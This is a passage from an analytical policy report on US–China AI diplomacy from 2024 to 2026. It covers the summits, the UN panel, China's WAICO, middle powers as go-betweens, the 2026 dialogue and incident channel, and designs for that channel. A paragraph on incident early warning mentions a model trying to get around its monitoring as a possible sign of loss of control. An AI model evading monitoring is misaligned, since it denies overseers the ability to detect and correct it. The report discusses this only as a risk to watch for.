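| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The summit texts are not binding, so refusing to sign one was mostly a way to send a message. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks for their frontier models. China's government took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical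 clarity on global governance. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. The United States was among them, although the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said during the summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI.

Britain had built its summit around the dangers of frontier models, while later hosts France and India gave more room to investment, access and development. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) treats this kind of agenda-setting as a source of power. In Tran's account, India used its 2023 chairmanship of the G20 (a group of large economies) to move the discussion of AI from precaution and security toward development and inclusion, and that language then appeared in later negotiations. A broader agenda attracts more signatures, but it leaves less time for the few risks that Washington and Beijing most need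 to discuss.

The military summits are the clearest failure. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the proposed principles, and neither the United States nor China did. A short paper from the Royal Australian Air Force concludes that middle powers now face a strategic choice about their role in shaping such rules. They could adopt rules for their own forces, but these would not cover the drones most likely to encounter each other in the South China Sea.

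China declined the nuclear text at Seoul in September 2024, but the text may still have helped prepare the Lima statement two months later, because Chinese officials had already seen a draft. Or Beijing may have preferred to make the concession directly to Washington.

### The United Nations and a rival in Shanghai

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met on July 6 and 7, 2026, in Geneva. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups.

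The panel presented its first report there. It estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. It also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but also allows them to accept it without acting.

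The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Experts convened by Brookings later that month disagreed about the result. Several saw it as the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence the rules for AI. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving models with published weights.

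Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Ethiopia, Venezuela and Cameroon, and reports that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called the organization a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

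WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The published summaries mention no duty to test models or report incidents, and no Western country has joined. Some experts at the Brookings meeting called the launch an exercise in optics. That may be too harsh, because many of the governments that joined say they want training and cheap models. But WAICO cannot bring the two rivals together, because the United States is not a member.

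Membership in both sides' groups may make a go-between's work harder. Kazakhstan joined WAICO and also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 members that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about such cases, which Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses. Under the draft, governments could not combine the Pax Silica declaration with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If Washington enforced such a rule, it would be pressing countries that have good relations with both sides, and so are best placed to carry messages between them, to give up one of those relationships.

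President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on how he described the regulation he opposed. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he opposes any "robust regulation" that would control and stifle the technology. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), the word is "globalist", which fits the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

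EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi, meeting Trump in Shenzhen, asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. It adds that in the Chinese account Trump also called for cooperation, though that account describes no specific mechanism. Trump seems to object more to rules that many countries write together than to talking with Beijing. If he called the rules he rejected "globalist", he left room for an arrangement with China alone.

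### Could Britain, Singapore or Switzerland carry messages?

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for emergency backchannels in case American–Chinese talks stall. Each has some relevant experience.

Britain has the most regular official contact with China on AI. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired a dialogue in Beijing on May 20, 2025. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) lists officials from China's planning, science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. The two sides agreed to pursue practical cooperation, as *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (Sun, 2025) reports. The same two chairs met again in Beijing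 a year later, according to *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (MLex, 2026). The United States held no AI dialogues with China during this period.

In January 2026 Britain and China set up a forum where security officials could discuss hacking in private. Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) attributes the forum to repeated hacking accusations that had soured relations. In November Britain's cybersecurity agency reportedly judged it "highly likely" that China would frequently use AI in hacking operations by 2028. A Chinese spokesperson replied that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

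A month later Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, publicly called for cooperation with Beijing on AI crisis hotlines. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that she announced no agreement.

There is no public evidence that Britain has carried a message about AI between Washington and Beijing. It would also be a weaker intermediary than Pakistan was in 1971. Britain shares intelligence closely with the United States, so Chinese officials have to assume that Washington will hear whatever they tell London. This would be a problem if they wanted to explore a concession without being held to it, but not if they wanted a message passed on, such as a notice that an attack was accidental. Britain has also made accusations against China, which may well be correct, while Pakistan had no comparable quarrel with China.

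Singapore takes sides less often. Tran describes its approach as selective alignment, working with the United States, China or the European Union on particular tasks without joining a bloc. It can do this partly because its strengths are in data centers, undersea cables and technical standards. These are easier to offer to several partners at once than South Korea's chip factories, which depend on both American equipment and Chinese customers. Singapore hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, with contributors from both the United States and China.

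Singapore also hosts the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defense ministers, which shows that a good host can provide a place to talk but cannot make rivals willing to use it. In June 2023, four months after the balloon crisis, China's defense minister refused a formal meeting there with Lloyd Austin, and the two men only shook hands at dinner. A year later Beijing was willing, and Austin held a full meeting with a new Chinese minister at the same forum.

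The American–Chinese AI talks of May 2024 and the UN dialogue both took place in Switzerland. The country offered a private, neutral venue, which is useful, but a shortage of venues had nothing to do with why the American–Chinese talks had no second round in 2024.

### Testing systems for both sides

Tran makes a more ambitious case for middle powers. Even the developers of a large AI model cannot fully explain why it produces a particular output, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons to keep its details secret, so neither rival can confirm what the other claims about its systems. Tran argues that the rivals must instead trust institutions that audit or certify the models. Drug regulators faced a similar problem and approved medicines based on trials and later monitoring, without always knowing how a drug worked. A technically capable state in good standing with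 both rivals could do the same for AI.

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed in simulated cyberattacks, when most governments had no access to the model. In October, Britain and Canada agreed that their institutes would share information about frontier risks and explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Both institutes belong to a loose international network that includes Japan, Kenya, the European Union and, at least on paper, the United States, but not China.

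Foreign testers' access to American models depends on the US government. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a British or Singaporean institute could download and test those without Beijing's permission. It still would not have access to unreleased or military systems, which are the ones that would worry a rival state most.

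Tran's three case studies, of South Korea, Singapore and India, do not yet show the role working, because none includes an AI system that Washington and Beijing both accepted as safe because a third country had certified it. South Korea skillfully used its importance in memory chips to win American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their factories in China. But it was bargaining for its own companies, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signaling that it might withdraw the waivers. Tran does not claim that a state's position directly produces influence.

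### What a coalition could bargain with

Middle powers have their best material leverage in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan and South Korea supply materials, production equipment and the high-speed memory that AI processors need. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that small groups of countries should organize around such complementary strengths instead of each trying to build everything at home. Middle powers also have skilled people. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, puts the combined US and Chinese share of AI talent at 61%, well below their 80% share of breakthrough research.

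Money is the main thing they lack, as figures from Brookings show.

| Investment | Amount |
|---|---|
| American private investment in AI, 2025 | About $286 billion |
| Chinese private investment in AI, 2025 (leaves out much state funding) | $12.4 billion |
| Expected capital spending by five American technology companies, 2026 | More than $700 billion |
| Planned EU "gigafactories" for AI computing, public and private money over several years | About €30 billion ($35 billion) |

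The whole European program equals about 5% of what the five companies may spend in one year, and its first sites are not due to open until around mid-2028. Much of this money would also buy American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organizations, plans to build its models for robots and factories on about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

Brookings sees more potential in public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works each year. If European, Japanese and South Korean governments committed part of their budgets to each other's suppliers, companies could borrow against those orders and build at scale. The European aircraft maker Airbus grew from binding orders of this kind. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American companies.

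Supply-chain leverage is hard to use more than once. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. A coalition that withheld lithography machines or memory chips could expect the same response, and Washington could retaliate first, since its export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure at all.

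The coalition proposals also have little to do with diplomacy between the two rivals. Brookings wants middle powers to avoid subordination, and Liu wants to spread bargaining power more evenly. A coalition could achieve both without making an American–Chinese hotline more likely. To affect safety, it would have to attach a safety condition to something it controls. For example, it could require developers to share incident reports before selling to its hospitals and power companies. This seems feasible for the European Union, because large American technology companies have already changed their behavior to keep access to its market. Chinese companies that give their models away would lose less if they were shut out.

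Some analysts think middle powers should accept their dependence and get the best terms they can. Chatham House concedes that alignment with one superpower has merit, since the next big advance in AI cyber abilities is unlikely to come from anywhere else. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes a related argument for competing to bring frontier AI into government and the economy, a contest that middle powers could lead. This is sound economic advice for many countries, but the suspension of June 2026 exposed a weakness in it as security policy when Anthropic's models became unavailable to America's allies along with everyone else.

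### Do forums matter without the two leaders?

Capri calls a coalition of middle powers the "next best hope" for AI safety, given that Washington and Beijing have put their own interests first. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American software company Palantir, rejects that idea. By Capri's account, Karp thinks AI safety means that America and its allies win the race. Palantir profits from the rivalry, but one can doubt that such a coalition would work without sharing Karp's politics. Two countries hold about nine-tenths of the largest AI computing capacity, and statements from the other 191 UN members cannot force either of them to talk.

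The recent record mostly supports this view. Lim and Kok report that the incident notification proposal of September 2026 came out of talks between American and Chinese officials. No third government has publicly claimed credit for it. Even advocates of a larger role for middle powers tend to agree that the United States and China have to take part. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against loss of control, but adds that this effort needs the support of both countries.

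Defenders reply that the forums keep people in contact when official talks stop. During the long gap in official AI talks after May 2024, both governments sent people to Paris and New Delhi. Unofficial contacts also took place on such occasions. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026), recorded on the sidelines of a UN conference on AI and security, R. David Edelman draws on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue to discuss the prospects for renewed official talks.

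The claim that summits help rival states by bringing their officials together is plausible but hard to test. Two delegations can spend three days in the same hall without speaking, and officials rarely publish what they say privately. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks two weeks after the Bletchley summit, but their staffs had been preparing for their meeting for months, so it is hard to credit the summit for the agreement. The case for forums therefore rests less on proven results than on how easy they make contact. Even a summit that produces only a weak text gives a Chinese arms control official and an American technology adviser a reason to be in the same city, and neither has to ask the other for a meeting.

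That benefit depends on the meetings continuing. The UN panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

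## The American–Chinese AI dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials had gone two years without a meeting devoted to AI when President Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026. By the end of September the two governments had named a new dialogue, promised a session in November and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected outsiders, including Britain's AI Security Institute, access to its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. The model made it easier to imagine that a criminal group might soon get hacking abilities that few intelligence services had, either by stealing such a model or by waiting for a developer to publish a similar one. Such a group would threaten Chinese banks as much as American ones. Chinese officials had a further reason to worry, because an American company controlled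 the model and they could presumably judge it only from what others published.

American language changed that spring, which fits this account. In Geneva in 2024, the American delegation had complained about China's own misuse of AI. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Mythos was probably one of several causes, since experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had discussed misuse by terrorists in February, two months before its release.

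Beijing gave a different account of the May summit, saying that Trump and Xi had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also presents the dialogue as something China announced. Lim and Kok write that the two sides discussed the idea in May but did not formalize it.

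A protocol against non-state actors would have required much more of China than a dialogue, which requires only that officials attend. To keep its most advanced models away from terrorists, Beijing would have had to stop many Chinese developers from publishing their models' weights. Neither government used the word "protocol" in what it published about AI in September.

Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a similar gap across the whole summit, with Washington advertising deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of May 17 also used that phrase. The doctrine matters for AI because China treats such talks as part of the wider relationship. In Geopolitechs' assessment, Beijing saw the Geneva meeting partly as a pillar of cooperation, like the two countries' earlier climate talks,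 while Washington saw a specialized channel for managing risk. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. If Beijing regards an AI dialogue in the same way, the dialogue could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Advice for the negotiators

On July 21 Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. They would be the first official AI dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai that month. They also expected the Americans to keep tightening controls on Chinese AI.

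Most outside advice was to keep the talks narrow. A July commentary from Brookings recommended that the two sides exchange technical practices without negotiating, and that they leave export controls, policy on open models and access to American models off the agenda. Tsinghua CISS thought misuse by non-state actors was the most promising place to start, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. These suggestions conflict somewhat, because officials who discuss how terrorists get hold of models will soon have to discuss open models.

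Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that draws on the 1998 maritime agreement between the two defense ministries. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow and is useful to both. The maritime talks lasted for many years, but China canceled them during the crisis over Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, so even a regular and narrow dialogue can fail when the two sides most need it.

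### An accusation, then a proposal

On September 8, less than two weeks before the talks, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of copying American models. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. This made the dispute harder to keep separate from diplomacy, because Washington was about to ask Beijing for help in keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands.

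China denied the accusation but did not cancel the talks, although it had suspended the cyber working group in 2014 when the United States charged Chinese officers. This time the Americans had accused companies and charged no officials, and Xi was about to make his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. Either fact could explain the milder response.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York on September 20. Bessent told reporters afterward that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might hold its next round in about two months. The United States had also proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but Bessent did not explain how it would work.

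The Chinese report of the same day, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade. It lists the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, among the participants, and its only sentence on AI says that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but in 2026 the officials in charge of tariffs took over on both sides. They had more authority and met more often, which probably helped them reach an agreement within days. They were also less likely than the Geneva delegations to know what a serious AI incident looks like.

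### The two texts of September

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) has three sentences on the dialogue and the channel, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes all three in full. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), also has three sentences on the subject.

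| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
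| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

The sentences match so closely that officials almost certainly agreed on them in advance. After Geneva, the two governments had described the event differently. Their broader language had also converged. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September both texts based it on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

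The disagreement over the name seems harmless so far, but it could confuse incident reporting. Trump prefers to call the whole technology "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost everything. An American duty officer who took "SI incident" in that sense might not report a dangerous failure in an ordinary model, while a Chinese counterpart reading "AI incident" would expect to hear about it. The two governments can avoid this by listing the events the term covers.

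The two dates also differ slightly, since only "by November" allows a meeting in October. Both texts call the meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments counted the AI part of the New York trade talks as the first.

Neither text defines an incident, names a responsible ministry or sets a date for opening the channel. By contrast, the White House document is precise about coal: for 2027 and again for 2028, it lists planned Chinese purchases of 10 million metric tons or more from American suppliers. In the Chinese list, the AI item comes between cooperation against drugs and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

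### A separate memorandum for the militaries

The Chinese text adds, after its eight numbered items, that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports both agreements and notes that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The militaries already have the Defense Telephone Link and the emergency rules of 2015, under which an urgent call can take a day to arrange. Neither government has said whether the new memorandum would replace those rules or add to them.

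The military memorandum and the AI channel are separate commitments, and it could be unclear which applies to some events. Suppose an AI-piloted Chinese drone flies at an American destroyer because its software has failed. This is a military crisis, which the memorandum should cover, but it is also an AI incident. The people who understand the failure may work for the drone's manufacturer, while those who must decide whether to shoot are on the ship. If the two governments have not agreed which channel to use, each may wait for a message on a channel the other is not using.

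### What officials thought they had agreed

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

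American officials were more concerned with limiting what the dialogue might become. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An incident channel fits these limits well because it lets each side learn of failures without restricting what either may build.

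### A speech and a chip rule in November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

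Bessent's speech went well beyond the September texts, which mention neither testing nor human judgment. It also reversed an American position. Before Geneva, an official had ruled out technical collaboration on frontier AI, and comparing test methods comes close to that. But he spoke only for the United States, and warned the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

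On November 16, six days after the speech and three days before Trump was to meet Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule applied to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, which lets them use advanced chips without importing them.

China could still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under license. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026).

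The chip rule and the copying accusation did not stop the talks, but both could make an incident channel less useful. A full incident notice would cover which model failed, where it was running and how the developer had trained it. If a Chinese company had rented restricted chips or trained its model on an American model's output, disclosing those details would give Washington evidence against it. The company would have good reason to tell its own government less, and Beijing would have less to pass on.

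### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting with much to cover. In opening remarks, Trump brought up Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, trade and American farmers. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability, and that Xi called for concrete steps to carry out the presidents' earlier agreements.

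The news about AI came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Bessent called the agreement very important but described it in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. These are quite different rules, as the table shows.

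| Invented case | Rule for "any military decisions" | Rule for "major military actions" | Rule for launching a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system fires nuclear weapons with no human decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A drone on patrol sinks a warship by itself | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Unclear |
| AI picks and strikes each target in an air campaign that a general ordered | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
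| An AI system jams a radar during a routine patrol | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The broadest version would rule out many autonomous weapons, which neither country seems likely to give up. The narrowest would change very little, since no government is known to want a machine to start a war. Bessent used the narrowest version in his last and most emphatic sentence, which is probably the best evidence of what the Americans think they accepted.

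Xi's call to keep AI under human control, as reported by EconoTimes, is compatible with Bessent's account but more general. It would apply to a hospital's diagnostic software as much as to a missile, and it does not commit China to a rule about military operations.

The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement of 2024 but rests on weaker evidence. The Lima statement dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House included the wording in its official readout, and the Chinese summary reportedly made the same point. The Shenzhen wording comes from a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Bessent paraphrased a private conversation. Its term "involved" is also weaker than Lima's "control", since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without time to check it is still involved. Bessent also mentioned other safeguards but didn't specify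 them.

Even so, the understanding might be useful. China had resisted commitments of this kind for years. If Beijing confirms a military rule in its own words, American diplomats can ask what it means for particular weapons. An unconfirmed report gives them much less basis for such questions.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the November exchange as still to come. As of December 5, there appears to be no public confirmation that delegations held a separate session, and so no attendee list.

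The two governments may have counted the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the exchange. The Korea Times had guessed in September that the phrase referred to that meeting, and Bessent had said that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue. If so, the exchange was a small part of an hour that also had to cover trade, Iran and oil, and specialists can hardly have compared testing methods in that time. The other possibilities are that the session was delayed or that officials met privately.

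There appears to be no public confirmation that the incident channel is operating. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes noted that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The delay is not yet alarming by historical standards. The Moscow–Washington hotline entered service on August 30, 1963, ten weeks after the two governments signed the memorandum establishing it, and the American–Chinese cyber hotline opened the year after Obama and Xi announced their agreement. The AI channel reached the ten-week mark by December 5. But the 1963 memorandum specified the circuits, the equipment and who would pay for them, while the 2026 negotiators had published no such details.

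Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of that meeting too, because the presidents still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that ends on January 10, 2027. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the summit.

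Politics in Washington may make the dialogue harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to the détente.

### First step, gesture or bargaining chip?

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua argued that a notification system could begin without strategic trust, and he thinks it could become the first American–Chinese mechanism designed for AI crises. George Chen of The Asia Group also considered the New York meeting a success, but told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". They may have been thinking of different subjects. Chen's examples of what would come later were AI weapons and distillation, where each side has a lot to lose. Notifying the other side that a model has escaped its developer's control requires much less, and the American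 and Soviet navies managed something similar despite their deep distrust of each other.

Sun's view, however, depends on procedures that neither government has published, such as designated contacts and a way to classify incidents. A channel should save officials from having to find the right person and agree on what kind of event they are discussing during a crisis, but it can't do that without such procedures.

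Skeptics can point to how little the two governments have specified. The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued its working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School expects the competition to change little, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage and the security concerns will remain.

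The skeptics are mostly right about what existed in early December. Neither government had given up anything it wanted, and the year's main written result was three sentences in each text. But the agreement is more specific than anything from the 2024 Geneva meeting, which produced no promises. Both governments have now put their names to the same basic commitments and could fail to keep them.

The argument that AI has become a bargaining chip in trade rests mainly on who negotiated. Bessent and He worked on AI at a trade meeting, and the presidents announced the result alongside coal and tariff cuts. China has withdrawn contact in retaliation before and could do so again if a tariff deal collapses. The Trump administration could likewise offer or delay technical talks to get better terms on rare earths, whose export China restricted in 2025.

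There is little evidence yet that either side has used the talks as leverage. China went ahead with them after the copying accusation and kept the Shenzhen meeting after the chip rule. If it had regarded the talks purely as leverage, it might have suspended them on either occasion. But both times Beijing also had a presidential summit and tariff cuts to protect, so trade may have kept the AI talks going. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than the two presidents' personal diplomacy. If the truce lapses in January and the AI officials still meet, it will be much clearer whether that effort has succeeded.

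## How an AI incident channel would work

The September agreement did not settle the details of how the AI channel would work. The fullest public design came two months earlier from Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They proposed a voluntary channel between the United States and China alone. Civilian agencies would run it, and it would carry only technical facts about incidents.

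Karson and Koh want to limit the channel to the United States and China because those countries lead in frontier AI and every extra party would bring its own agenda. They prefer civilian hosts because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. A voluntary channel would require little of either government, but Beijing might still demand concessions for joining, as it has with earlier channels. Karson and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel about equally exposed. They see some signs of that, such as China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

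The channel would not handle "clearly adversarial" incidents that one state attributes to another. This is the hardest of the channel's rules to apply, because a government that finds AI agents inside its power grid does not yet know whether it is under attack, and that is when it most needs to ask. The rule makes sense if it excludes only cases where the victim has already concluded that the other state attacked it. If officials had to be confident that an event was accidental before using the line, they could not use it to find out whether the event was an attack.

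In September, IAPS published a larger plan by Godek and Elmgren. It would put notification inside a standing dialogue that also writes shared definitions, exchanges routine information and reviews incidents afterward. The dialogue's subgroups would include industry representatives. Existing defense channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as a malfunctioning drone near a destroyer.

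Other proposals differ mostly in how much the two sides should settle before they start. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents that worry them, some of it already public, without first negotiating what each must disclose. They could start almost at once, but discussing public incidents would not show whether either side would share something embarrassing.

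Kelly and Beall describe a method from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) for catching loss of control earlier, based on how intelligence agencies watch for signs of a coming crisis. Such warnings would be more useful than a notice after the fact, but also harder to share. The signs would mostly appear inside companies' laboratories, perhaps as a model's attempts to get around its monitoring, so a government that passed them on would be telling a rival about its companies' unreleased systems. IST's method therefore seems better suited, at first, to each government's own use. Chan's approach could supply the routine messages for a channel like the one Karson and Koh propose.

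### Who would answer

The people at each end of the channel need the expertise to understand a technical report and the authority to act on it. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the bodies able to test frontier models are mostly separate from those with power over them.

| Body | What it would bring | What it lacks |
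|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | The government's deepest experience of testing frontier models | Power to license a model or stop its release |
| State Department, US | Diplomats, and experience of running the American nuclear risk reduction center | Its own model testers |
| Treasury, US | Bessent's access to the president and his lead in the talks | Staff, and a traditional role in AI policy |
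| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Classified cyber expertise and bureaucratic weight | Distance from spying and offensive hacking |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Authority over AI companies, technical staff and closeness to top leaders | A clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks |
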